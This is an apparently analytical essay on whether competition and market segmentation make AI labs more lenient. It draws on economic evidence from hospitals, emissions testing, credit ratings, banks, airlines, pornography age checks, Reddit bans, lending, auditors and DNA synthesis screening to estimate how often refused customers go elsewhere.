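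Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.086 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition made no difference.

Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. A single experiment, such as the one with the mice, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

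In 26 of the designs, bad behaviour improved a participant's chance of winning, as cutting safety does in a race. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between these and the other 19, although they had too few designs to detect a small one.

The average effect suggests that softening competition would improve behaviour only a little. Segmentation would probably have an even smaller effect, because it only weakens competition, whereas these experiments removed it. But the participants were strangers competing for small sums in short online tasks. A lab that expects to go out of business if it loses is under far more pressure than a £10 prize can create.

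### "If I don't, someone else will"

Ziegler and colleagues note that British politicians have defended arms exports by arguing that another country would supply the weapons anyway. A lab could use the same argument to justify serving a customer it would prefer to refuse. The argument mostly didn't apply in the mouse experiment, because a seller who refused to trade could usually save a mouse.

Ziegler and colleagues tested the excuse that someone else would make the trade anyway. Each market had five buyers and five sellers, and every trade cancelled a vaccine donation worth €1.50. In one version, each person could trade at most three units, so if a seller refused, nobody else could sell those units. In another, any trader could supply or buy all 15 units. The profit per unit shrank as trading went on, until the buyer and seller had only €0.20 to share on each of the last units.

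| | Each trader limited to three units | Any trader can replace another |
|---|---|---|
| Units traded, as a share of the maximum | 78% | 99% |
| Traders who tried to trade the least profitable units | 32% | 83% |

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether trading rose simply because the least scrupulous people could now trade as much as they liked. They formed groups of people with similar, middling concern for the donations, and told them so. These groups still traded 99.8 percent of the units.

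Believing that others would trade made people more willing to trade themselves. Before one of the later units, Ziegler and colleagues told some groups that many traders had been active at that point in an earlier session, and told others that hardly any had. Among those who could make the first offers, about 70 percent tried to trade after hearing that many had been active, compared with 44 percent after hearing that hardly any had. Each trader was therefore easy to replace partly because others were also using the excuse that someone else would trade anyway.

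This experiment comes closest to the displacement problem, but it did not vary segmentation. All the traders dealt in the same good, and no group of customers had special needs. A segment that only one lab can serve resembles the market with limits, because a refusal there reduces the total. If other labs could adapt their general models for the refused customer, the market is more like the one without limits and the excuse applies fully, even if each lab normally keeps to its own segment.

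Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech that found the same excuse in committee decisions. This suggests that AI labs might reason this way too, although an organisation might be less prone to it than a student in an experiment.

#### When a shared norm defeats the excuse

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied whether people whose actions others would condemn still use the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will." An earlier version of the paper (2017) reported that participants did not use this excuse when a social norm classed a selfish action as immoral. When no such norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant would otherwise do so. The published version says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits use of the excuse.

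Ziegler and colleagues found that participants traded almost everything when traders could replace one another, even though they considered cancelling a donation inappropriate. They considered it about equally inappropriate when traders could not replace one another. Participants traded despite this norm perhaps because it was weak, since the average rating was close to "somewhat socially inappropriate", the milder of the two negative options.

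If labs behave similarly, the excuse should be weakest for uses that nearly all of them strongly condemn, such as building biological weapons. It should be stronger for some kinds of military work, which one lab may refuse and another may consider a duty.

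## Regulated industries: does competition make firms less careful?

A hospital or bank that cuts corners can lose its licence, a much larger penalty than the few pounds a volunteer can lose in an experiment. Economists have found mixed effects of competition on such firms. After a reform in 2006, English hospitals with more rivals appear to have reduced deaths among their patients. In New York, garages with more rivals more often passed polluting cars in emissions tests. The two industries differ in what customers can see when they choose a supplier and in what they want.

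| Industry | Who chooses the supplier | What they can easily compare | What they want | Who else bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals since 2006 | Patients, with their doctors | Waiting times and some measures of quality | Good care | Few others |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Local health authorities | Prices | Good care at low cost | Patients |
| Emissions testing | Car owners | Whether their car passes | A pass | Everyone who breathes the air |
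| Credit ratings | Companies that issue bonds | The rating they receive | A high rating | Investors |
| Banks | Depositors | Interest rates | A high rate, because the government insures their money | The deposit insurer |
| Airlines | Passengers | Fares and timetables | A cheap and safe flight | People on the ground, rarely |

### Hospitals: patients who want good care

Treatment in England's National Health Service (NHS) is free to patients. Before 2006, family doctors usually sent them to a local hospital that had a contract with the health authority. The government then gave patients a choice of several hospitals for planned treatment and published information to help them choose. It also replaced negotiated prices with a fixed price for each treatment. A hospital could now earn more by attracting patients, but it could not attract them by charging less.

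In *Death by Market Power* (working paper 2011, journal article 2013), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper compared hospitals' death rates in 2003 and 2007. The reform applied to the whole country, so they had no unaffected hospitals to use as a comparison. But a right to choose changes little where patients can reach only one hospital, so they tested whether death rates fell further where hospitals had more rivals.

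Gaynor and colleagues measured concentration with a standard index, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' percentage shares of patients. The index is 10,000 if one hospital treats everybody and 2,000 if five hospitals treat equal numbers. A good hospital attracts more patients, which makes its market look more concentrated, so they predicted each hospital's share from facts such as its distance from patients instead of using patients' actual choices.

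After the reform, a 10 percent fall in concentration was associated with a 2.46 percent fall in deaths from heart attacks. For the average hospital, this would lower the death rate from 13.2 to about 12.9 percent. Deaths from all causes fell by about 0.7 percent, and hospitals did not spend more. The same comparison between 2001 and 2003, before the reform, showed no effect. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) also found that heart attack deaths fell faster in competitive areas after 2006.

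Pollock, Macfarlane and Greener (2012) objected that people having a heart attack do not choose a hospital, because an ambulance takes them to the nearest suitable one. Even among patients the reform did cover, fewer than half of those surveyed in 2008 remembered being offered a choice. Pollock and colleagues attributed the fall in deaths to better prevention and better heart treatment.

Bloom, Cooper and colleagues answered an earlier version of this criticism in *A response to Pollock et al. (2011)*. They studied heart attacks partly because these patients do not choose their hospital. If the sickest patients sought out the best hospitals, those hospitals would have high death rates despite giving good care. Bloom and colleagues argued that competition for planned operations improves the management of the whole hospital, which also helps emergency patients. Managers may respond to the threat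 of losing patients even if few patients move.

Later evidence that the reform reduced deaths is weaker. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, followed patients until 2011 and allowed for different types of heart attack. They found no statistically clear effect on heart attack deaths. The death rate after hip fractures fell by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5 percent, but the confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.22 points.

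The results differ for planned operations, the ones for which hospitals actually compete. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2020) measured how often patients had to return to hospital as an emergency after such an operation. For a hospital with an average number of rivals, the reform raised this rate by 0.57 percentage points after hip replacements, from 5.72 percent, and by 0.30 points after knee replacements, from 1.9 percent. It had no effect on the rate after heart bypasses. The effects probably differed because, at the fixed price, hospitals lost more money on hip and knee replacements than on bypasses.

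The two-lab model gives the same result when prices are fixed. With a margin of m per customer, both labs choose

s = vm/(2tk)

Easier switching lowers t, the strength of buyers' tastes, which raises safety, as the government hoped when it gave patients a choice. But if m is zero or negative, a lab gains nothing by attracting another customer, however much that customer values safety.

Competition had a worse record in the NHS of the 1990s, when health authorities bargained with hospitals over price and had very little information about quality. In *Competition and Quality*, Burgess, Gossage and Propper found that competition seemed to be associated with more deaths after heart attacks. Propper also worked on the study of the 2006 reform, so a general bias in favour of markets probably does not explain the later result. But the government changed both pricing and information between the two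 periods, so comparing them does not show which change mattered more.

Evidence from other countries is also mixed. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe*, a review of 14 studies, reports that more competition was associated with better care in eight studies and worse care in one. The other five had mixed results or found no link. One of those five is from Lombardy, Italy, where only hospital managers see the annual quality rankings. That would fit the idea that competition helps only when patients can see quality, but another study from Lombardy found that hospitals respond to their rivals' quality.

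### Emissions tests: car owners who want a pass

New York State requires car owners to have their vehicles' emissions systems tested at private garages. As in the English hospitals, the government fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. But owners want a pass whether or not the car is clean, and the pollution harms other people.

A garage earns little from the test itself and hopes the owner will come back for repairs, which can cost more than $2,000 a year for an older car. Owners whose cars fail are 11 percent less likely to return the following year, so a strict garage loses business.

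Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates for similar cars in similar areas. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. About 7 percent of cars fail, so this means that roughly one in 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times this effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to the fifth or sixth rival.

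Garages choose where to open, so places with many garages may differ from other places in ways the data do not record. Bennett and colleagues accept that they cannot prove competition causes leniency, but some of their other comparisons make it more likely. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a university or a police department, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect also appeared only in cars built before 2001, for which the rules make cheating easier. A mechanic can erase a car's record of faults, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car has been driven enough for a valid test. Older cars can pass with two of these indicators unset, and newer cars with only one.

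The results for luxury cars bear most directly on segmentation. Their owners switch garages less often than other drivers, perhaps because their time is worth more or because they avoid cheap repair shops. Additional rivals made garages more lenient towards ordinary cars but had no clear effect on luxury ones. This matches the formula for s if s stands for leniency instead of safety. When customers have stronger preferences between garages and are harder to win over, a garage gains less by being lenient.

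New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones. With no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate was about 0.96 percentage points lower than an established one's. Each nearby rival narrowed the difference by 0.22 points, so new garages were more lenient only with five or more rivals nearby, and the average garage had 1.6. Bennett and colleagues describe new garages as leading a race to the bottom, but their estimates support this only in crowded places.

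Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more cars would have failed over the four years if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. That is about 0.14 percent of all tests. But owners will travel further than 0.2 miles for an easy pass, so the full effect of competition may be larger. Bennett and colleagues also estimate that these 39,000 cars polluted as much as a million average cars, assuming they were among the dirtiest on the road. The pollution estimate is probably too high, because the test can also detect faults before they become severe.

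### Credit ratings: borrowers who want a high grade

A company that issues bonds pays a credit rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay them. A higher rating lets the company borrow more cheaply, but investors lose money if the rating is too generous. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this market for most of the twentieth century. A third agency, Fitch, then became a serious competitor.

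In 2011, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared industries in which Fitch had gained more of the ratings market with those in which it had gained less. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. Bennett and colleagues compare this to what happened at the garages. A generous rating suits the company that pays for it but serves investors who rely on it poorly.

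Unlike a car owner, a bond issuer needs other people to believe the result. If investors stop trusting an agency, its high ratings are worth little to the companies that buy them. An agency therefore has a reputation to protect, so competition might not lead it to inflate its ratings.

Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang reexamined the question in 2015 and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have gained share in industries whose companies would have received high ratings anyway. The emissions study is much stronger evidence that competition leads to leniency, because it covers thousands of separate local markets and includes several groups of cars or garages that competition should not affect.

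### Testing the pattern on banks and airlines

These studies suggest that competition gives paying customers more of what they want and can see. It tends to improve care when customers want good care and the fixed price covers its cost, but it tends to increase harm when customers want leniency and other people bear the harm. Fixing the price does not prevent this, since the garages could not compete on price and competed on leniency instead.

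Banks seem to fit the second case. Most depositors have little reason to care how a bank invests, because the government insures their money. If the insurance premium does not depend on risk, a bank that takes big risks keeps the gains and leaves much of any loss to the insurer. Competition should then make banks riskier.

*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tested this idea on large American banks. State laws had long protected banks by limiting where their rivals could open branches. As states relaxed these limits, competition increased and a bank's licence became less valuable. Keeley found that banks with more market power, measured by their market value relative to the book value of their assets, held more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. This is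 evidence that franchise value makes banks more careful. But a bank's market value also reflects how well its managers run it, and good managers might keep a bank safe however many competitors it has.

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the studies of competition and bank risk and called the evidence "mixed". They also showed that a lack of competition can make banks riskier, because a bank with few rivals charges borrowers more. Suppose a company borrows 100 and can choose between a safe project that returns 120 and a gamble that has a 40 percent chance of returning 135 and otherwise returns nothing. If the company must repay 105, the safe project leaves it with 15 and the gamble with 12 on average. If it must repay 115, the safe project leaves it with 5 and the gamble with 8 on average. The higher interest rate therefore gives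 the company a reason to gamble, and the bank bears much of the loss if the gamble fails.

Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, looked for this effect among about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. In both samples, banks facing more competition were less likely to fail. The countries differ in many other ways, and the American data cover a single year, so the study does not settle the question either. But it shows that what depositors want is not enough to predict the effect of competition, because the interest rate borrowers pay also changes how much risk they take.

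Airline passengers care a great deal about safety but can hardly observe it. Suppose one airline has a fatal accident every 5 million flights on average and another every 10 million, and each makes 500,000 flights a year. The first will have an accident about every 10 years and the second about every 20, so passengers would need decades to learn which is safer, while they can compare fares in a minute. If airlines follow the same pattern as hospitals, competition on price should make them less careful.

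A 1990 study by the economist Nancy Rose looked at 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, and this pattern was stronger among the smaller carriers. An airline short of money may postpone maintenance or training, and one close to bankruptcy has little future profit to protect.

Rose's result, however, is about profit, which depends on more than competition. For most of those years, a federal board set fares and decided who could fly where. A spell of bad management could also have both reduced an airline's profits and made its flights more dangerous. After Congress began to let airlines set their own fares in 1978, competition increased sharply, but the accident rate kept falling. Better aircraft and federal safety inspections probably contributed, so competition may still have slowed the improvement, though it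 clearly didn't reverse the trend.

The results for banks and airlines suggest that how careful firms are depends on their profits as well as their customers' wishes. Segmentation could therefore make firms more careful by raising their profits, even if customers cannot see the difference in care. The evidence is not strong. Economists disagree about the effect on banks, and the link between profit and safety was weaker for large airlines, which resemble the leading AI labs more than small airlines do.

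### Which AI customers resemble which case

Like a patient choosing a hospital, a company that uses AI to process invoices wants good quality and can partly judge it, in this case by counting errors. Competition for such customers should make models more reliable, so models could become less reliable if segmentation left each lab without rivals in its own segment.

But no government fixes the price of AI. Buyers can compare prices exactly but may learn little about how a model behaves in rare situations. Buyers who mainly compare prices are more like the health authorities of the 1990s, while those who worry about rare but serious failures are more like airline passengers. A hospital might count a model's errors in routine paperwork every week but have no way to tell how often the model will give dangerous advice.

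When consumers pay a flat monthly subscription, heavy users may cost a lab more than they pay. The lab then has little reason to attract them with a better product. They resemble the patients who needed a new hip, so more competition for them might bring slower or less careful answers.

A customer who wants help with hacking or covert surveillance resembles the car owner who wants a pass. The lab can please this customer by relaxing its limits, and other people bear the harm. The emissions study suggests that competition for such customers leads to leniency, and that labs would be less tempted if those customers rarely switched. But the garages' prices were fixed, whereas labs set their own. Customers who rarely switch are harder to win but can also be more profitable, and in the two-lab model these effects cancel out. Segmentation might then do nothing to reduce leniency.

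How the market divides also matters. Owners of luxury cars want to pass the test as much as anyone else but, unlike other owners, they rarely change garages. If AI labs divide the market by industry, each will have some customers who want fewer limits and many who do not. If one lab instead specialises in customers who dislike limits, they can get leniency without threatening to leave, because the lab already sells it.

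A lab that chooses and pays the outside firm that audits its safety can want leniency, like a company buying a credit rating. More competition among auditors could then make their reports more generous. The result of Bae, Kang and Wang gives some reason to hope that auditors would protect their reputations, provided that outsiders could eventually discover which reports were wrong, as they can with bond ratings because defaults are public.

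### Where the comparison fails

New York has thousands of garages, while only a few labs build the most capable models. Having few suppliers would not by itself prevent leniency, since a garage's first rival had the largest effect on how lenient it was. But the average effect of competition is less useful for predicting what happens with AI, because a single lab's decision could change what millions of people can do with it, while one unusually strict or lax garage hardly changes New York's pollution. Distance also protects a garage from most of its competitors, but customers can reach any lab's model over the internet.

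The garages also became more lenient despite frequent inspections. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, with at least one at every garage. These audits and customer complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. Hospitals, banks and airlines have inspectors too. AI labs mostly work without an inspector who can take away their licence, so competition for customers who want leniency could affect them more. A lab may not even need to break a rule to be lenient, because the law lets labs set many of the limits on how their models are used.

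These studies provide evidence about competition for customers but little about the capability race, because firms in these industries were not racing to build a product that might replace all competing products. A hospital that reduces its death rate, for example, does not gain the means to treat every patient in the country.

These studies also measure harm that occurs often enough to count. The hospital studies cover hundreds of thousands of patients, and the emissions study covers millions of tests. If a garage wrongly passes a car, the next inspection can still catch the fault. Even after a plane crash, which is rare, investigators can study the wreckage and the industry can correct its mistakes. If an AI system caused a catastrophe on a much larger scale, people might not get a comparable chance to learn from the first failure. Years of good results with ordinary errors would not show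 that labs were careful enough to prevent such a catastrophe.

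## Regulated industries: where refused customers go

A customer refused by one supplier can switch to another, get around the refusal, or give up. Researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes from suppliers' sales alone. The clearest measurements come from American pornography websites, where researchers tracked the same devices before and after the largest site blocked their users. Evidence from online forums, lending, auditing and DNA synthesis is less exact, but it covers customers with very different reasons to keep looking.

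### Age checks on pornography websites

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring age verification on websites where more than a third of the content is pornographic. Sites that don't comply can be fined up to $5,000 a day. According to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), 25 states had such laws active by January 2026, and the laws will probably last because of a Supreme Court ruling in their favour.

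Pornhub blocked all visitors, including adults, in nearly all of these states. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest sites, have a Czech owner and carried on as before, relying on the difficulty of enforcing a state law against a foreign company. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, suggest that Pornhub complied because it was the best-known site and had already faced a scandal over child pornography. This resembles the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, in which the established company faces the stricter limit, except that the laxer suppliers here were also large and familiar.

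Brown and colleagues used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users between 2022 and 2024. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had blocked access with devices in states where it had not, from 16 weeks before each block to eight weeks after. The records identify a device's home area however it connects, so they include visits through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location.

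Before the blocks, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 largest pornography sites. Of this, 2.29 minutes went to sites that never restricted access. The table shows what had happened to the other 2.39 minutes by the second month.

| Time previously spent on restricted sites | Minutes per week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continued on the same sites, mainly through VPNs | 1.41 | 59% |
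| Moved to unrestricted sites | 0.49 | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 21% |

The displacement share is therefore 21 percent if all the time on restricted sites counts as refused. But people still spent more than half of that time on those sites. Of the 0.98 minutes they no longer spent there, they moved half to another supplier and gave up the other half.

Under the break-even rule, a refusal lowers harm only if the displacement share is below a/b. If the time that continued through VPNs is as harmful as before, total harm is 2.39a before the blocks and 1.41a + 0.49b after them. The blocks then lower harm only if b is less than 2a, which is also what the rule gives for a displacement share of one half. Putting 21 percent into the rule would treat the VPN time as if it had stopped, and would wrongly suggest that the blocks reduce harm even if a minute on an unrestricted site is almost five times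 as harmful.

| Harm per minute on unrestricted sites | Total harm after the blocks | Change |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.90a | −21% |
| 1.5a | 2.15a | −10% |
| 2a | 2.39a | none |
| 3a | 2.88a | +21% |

Brown and colleagues did not measure harm, so nobody can say which row applies. Critics feared the laws would push people towards obscure and more dangerous sites, but Brown and colleagues found no meaningful movement to the more than 200,000 smaller pornography sites in the records. Almost all the displaced time went to XVideos and XNXX.

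These are shares of minutes, most of which come from a small number of heavy users. Among devices that visited any pornography site, the top third averaged 36.8 minutes a week and the bottom third 0.13. If light users were quicker to give up, the share of people who stopped could be much higher than 21 percent.

The laws aim to protect children, but the panel contains only adults, and the indirect evidence about minors is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 cut their use less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But use on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without. The panel also misses private browsing and consists mostly of desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on their phones.

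A supplier and a regulator would read these results differently. Pornhub could say that a fifth of the time people spent on sites like its own had disappeared. A state government would see a fall of only 10 percent in time spent on the 25 largest sites, because about half of that time was on sites that ignored the law from the start.

#### Why changes in popularity are not displacement shares

Displacement is easy to overestimate, as an earlier study shows. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to compare states that passed age-verification laws with a weighted mix of states that did not. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell 51 percent relative to what the comparison predicted. Searches for XVideos rose 48.1 percent and searches for VPNs rose 23.6 percent. The results held up across 3,200 estimates that used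 different reasonable methods.

Google reports searches for each term relative to that term's own peak, so a percentage point means a different number of searches for each site. Dividing the 48.1 percent rise for XVideos by the 51 percent fall for Pornhub therefore does not give the share of Pornhub's visitors who went to XVideos. Suppose people in a state made 1,000 searches a week for Pornhub and 400 for XVideos. Searches for Pornhub would fall by 510 and searches for XVideos would rise by 192. Even if every new search for XVideos came from a former Pornhub visitor, the displacement share would be 38 percent, rather than the 94 percent that dividing the percentages gives.

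Searches can also rise when use falls. Lang and colleagues found that searches for the word "porn" rose 4.3 percent, while Brown and colleagues found that time spent on pornography sites fell about 8 percent. Someone whose usual site has closed may search several times for a replacement and then watch less than before.

Brown and colleagues report a case that is closer to a lab's own decision to refuse a use. After a *New York Times* article about child pornography, Pornhub removed all videos from unverified uploaders, although no new law required it. Madio and colleagues studied website traffic and found that some of Pornhub's visitors then moved to competing sites. A supplier that acts alone can therefore lose business even to rivals with much the same product, but traffic data do not show how many of the removed videos people then watched elsewhere.

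### Banned communities

An online forum depends on its members, while an ordinary website loses little of its appeal when other visitors leave. Reddit, which hosts thousands of forums, banned r/Incels in 2017 and r/The_Donald in 2020. r/Incels was for "involuntary celibates", men who blame women for their lack of relationships, and r/The_Donald was for supporters of Donald Trump. When Reddit began to sanction the forums, both communities set up their own websites and encouraged members to move there.

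Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied both moves in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020). They compared each community's activity and language before and after its move, and followed individual users. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after moving. Posts by users from r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation, but the Incels did not show the same overall increase. Only one of the two cases therefore supports the idea that banned communities become smaller but more extreme.

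Under the break-even rule, if a ban reduces a community's posts by 60 percent and the other 40 percent continue elsewhere, total harm rises only if each remaining post does more than 2.5 times as much harm as before. But hostile language is a poor measure of that harm. A hateful post on a private website reaches fewer strangers than one on Reddit, so it may distress outsiders less even if its language is worse.

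Violence is different because a few committed members may be enough to plan it. In the days before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, users of the site that replaced r/The_Donald discussed how to get into the building. Nobody knows whether they would have done so on Reddit, but if they had, Reddit's staff could have removed the posts and warned the police. The ban ended that monitoring, a loss that counts against a refusal in the break-even calculation.

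Bans may also improve the behaviour of people who stay with the original supplier, a benefit that a count of displaced users would not measure. In 2017, Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues examined two hateful forums that Reddit had banned in 2015. Many of the forums' members left Reddit, and those who stayed used at least 80 percent less hate speech than before.

### Lending outside the banks

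Borrowers are not attached to a lender the way forum members are attached to their friends, and one lender's money is as good as another's. After the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators adopted rules that made several kinds of lending more expensive for banks. Fewer of these rules applied to lenders that do not take deposits, often called non-banks or shadow banks.

In 2018, Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru reported that non-banks' share of new American mortgages had nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. They compared places by how exposed local banks were to four changes, including higher capital requirements and a wave of mortgage lawsuits. Banks cut back more on mortgage lending where they were more exposed, and non-banks filled part of the gap. The economists estimated that regulation caused about 60 percent of the non-banks' growth and better technology about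 30 percent.

A displacement share would measure how much of the banks' lost lending the non-banks replaced, and neither number measures that. The non-banks' market share can rise even if no borrower moves. Suppose banks make 70 loans and non-banks make 30. If a new rule leads banks to refuse 30 borrowers, and all 30 give up, the non-banks' share rises from 30 to 43 percent. The 60 percent figure estimates how much of the non-banks' growth came from regulation. The displacement share must have been below 100 percent, because the non-banks only partly filled the gaps.

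It is hard to judge whether this made mortgages more dangerous. Non-banks sell most of their loans, largely through government-backed agencies that set conditions on the loans they accept. A borrower who moves to a non-bank therefore often has to meet the same conditions as before. This limits b, the harm from each displaced loan, even though bank regulators do not supervise the lender. The later model by Buchak, Matvos and colleagues includes both kinds of lender and the market for existing loans. In that model, disruptions to this market affect lending much more than changes in banks' capital requirements do, after accounting for business that moves between banks and non-banks.

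#### Loans to companies with heavy debts

In 2013, US regulators issued guidance to banks on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. They warned that debt above six times a company's yearly earnings would raise concerns in most industries. In *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, Kim, Plosser and Santos found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the regulators clarified it in 2014. Some of the lending then moved to non-banks.

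Kim and colleagues did not find that non-banks had laxer lending policies than banks. If that means b is about equal to a, then by the break-even rule the guidance reduced harm unless every refused loan moved. But Kim and colleagues also found that non-banks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new leveraged lending, so part of the risk may have returned to the banks that had stopped making the loans.

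The banks may still have had some protection from losses. Suppose a bank refuses to lend a company 100, and instead lends 60 to a fund that adds 40 of its own money and makes the loan. The fund absorbs the first 40 of any loss, so the bank loses nothing if the loan loses 30, and loses 10 if the loan loses 50. The bank is safer than if it had made the loan itself, but a severe recession could still hurt it. An AI lab could be in a similar position if it refused a customer and then sold access to a reseller that accepted that customer.

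### Auditors and their riskiest clients

Joseph Gerakos and Chad Syverson point out that the law requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to buy audits, and that no service from outside the audit industry can legally replace one. Almost every listed company that an auditor drops must therefore find another auditor or leave the stock market, whereas a company refused a loan can sometimes do without one.

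In 2002, the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed after the accounting scandal at its client Enron, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts and created a regulator for auditors. The act did not require large auditors to drop risky clients, but it increased the work per client, and Andersen's collapse showed that a scandal could wipe out an auditor's franchise value. Many companies moved from the four remaining large firms, the Big 4, to smaller ones.

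Hogan and Martin (2009), in *Risk Shifts in the Market for Audits*, found that the "second tier", the mid-sized firms just below the Big 4, was taking on riskier clients from the Big 4 while dropping some of its own riskiest clients. Each tier may therefore have passed its riskiest clients to the one below. Dey and Robin, in *The Post-SOX evolution of the client portfolio of the second tier*, found that the second tier's new clients had more weaknesses in their internal controls than its existing ones, and had more often had to correct their published accounts.

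Large firms may have dropped these clients for reasons other than risk. Wayne Landsman, Karen Nelson and Brian Rountree, also writing in 2009, found little sign that large auditors had become more sensitive to risk after Enron. They gave more weight to a mismatch between auditors and clients at a time when large firms were short of staff. A small company that needed little from a global auditor was an obvious client to drop. If small companies also tended to be riskier, risk would have moved to smaller auditors even without any firm refusing a client because of risk.

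Between 1989 and 2010, financially stressed companies increasingly used regional auditors, partly because larger firms dropped them as clients, according to *The changing relationship between audit firm size and going concern*. This made the audit market more segmented by risk, as the theory of differing safety levels would predict if large auditors had more to lose.

The break-even rule is hardest to meet when nearly every refused client finds another auditor. If 95 percent do, a refusal lowers harm only if b is less than about 1.05a, so the new auditor must be nearly as strict as the old one. Evidence conflicts on whether new auditors are that strict. Company filings show that changes in accounting estimates that raise reported profits become more common after companies switch auditors, and that companies making such changes are more likely to have to lower those profits later. This suggests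 that some managers switch to find a more lenient auditor. But *The changing relationship between audit firm size and going concern* challenges the assumption that larger auditors are stricter, and argues that regional firms had become more willing to warn that a client might not survive.

When a troubled company moves to a smaller auditor, its later failures do not by themselves show that the new auditor was careless, because the troubles began before the move. The large firms benefit from dropping such a client whether or not investors do, because any later scandal will damage another auditor's reputation.

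### DNA suppliers and dangerous orders

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, and a few of these orders could help someone build a dangerous virus. In 2009, several of the largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and to check who their customers were. The consortium has said that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

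The share of refused orders that go ahead elsewhere need not be 20 percent. If consortium members refuse 100 dangerous orders a year among millions of harmless ones, a supplier with 1 percent of the market could easily fill all 100. The share could therefore be anywhere from zero to 100 percent, depending on whether the refused buyers know about that supplier and how hard they try. There are no published data on what refused buyers do next.

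Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt instead tested what suppliers will ship. With the FBI's knowledge, they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them, according to results made public in 2024. The buyer was a real biosecurity organisation, which may have reassured some suppliers, so the test does not show how they would have treated a suspicious stranger. But it suggests that displacement matters less than failure to detect dangerous orders, because a malicious buyer whose order passes the check has no reason to look for a laxer supplier.

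Screening in the United States began as voluntary, and the government supported it with guidance in 2010. A 2024 framework would have required researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced. The framework did not bind buyers using private money, who could still have chosen a supplier that did not screen. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the European Union.

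DNA with the same sequence is equally dangerous whoever makes it, so b is about equal to a when another supplier fills the order. A refusal then lowers harm if even a few buyers give up, and does society little harm if none do. Suppliers can also report refused orders to the authorities, and so keep some of the benefit of monitoring without supplying the DNA. But a low displacement share is less reassuring here than in lending, because the few buyers who keep looking could account for nearly all the harm.

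### What makes refused customers move

These cases differ in how badly customers need the product, how easily they can switch and how good the alternatives are.

| Customers refused by | Need for the product | Cost of switching | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography sites | Optional | Almost none | Large sites with similar videos | Half the time that left moved, and half stopped |
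| Reddit | Optional | Low for each member, high for a whole community | A new site with fewer people | Both communities shrank |
| Banks (mortgages) | Strong | Moderate | Similar loans from non-banks | Non-banks filled part of the gap |
| Large auditors | Required by law | Moderate | Smaller auditors with the same legal powers | Nearly all must find another auditor |
| DNA suppliers that screen | Varies greatly | Low | The same DNA | Unknown |

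Not everyone switches, even when switching is easy. An unrestricted pornography site was free and seconds away, yet half the viewing time that restricted sites lost did not move to other sites. Some displacement is also temporary. When a ban threatened TikTok in January 2025, more than 3 million users moved to the Chinese app Xiaohongshu within two days, but Lang and colleagues describe the migration as brief. A study that ended after a week would have greatly overestimated the lasting effect.

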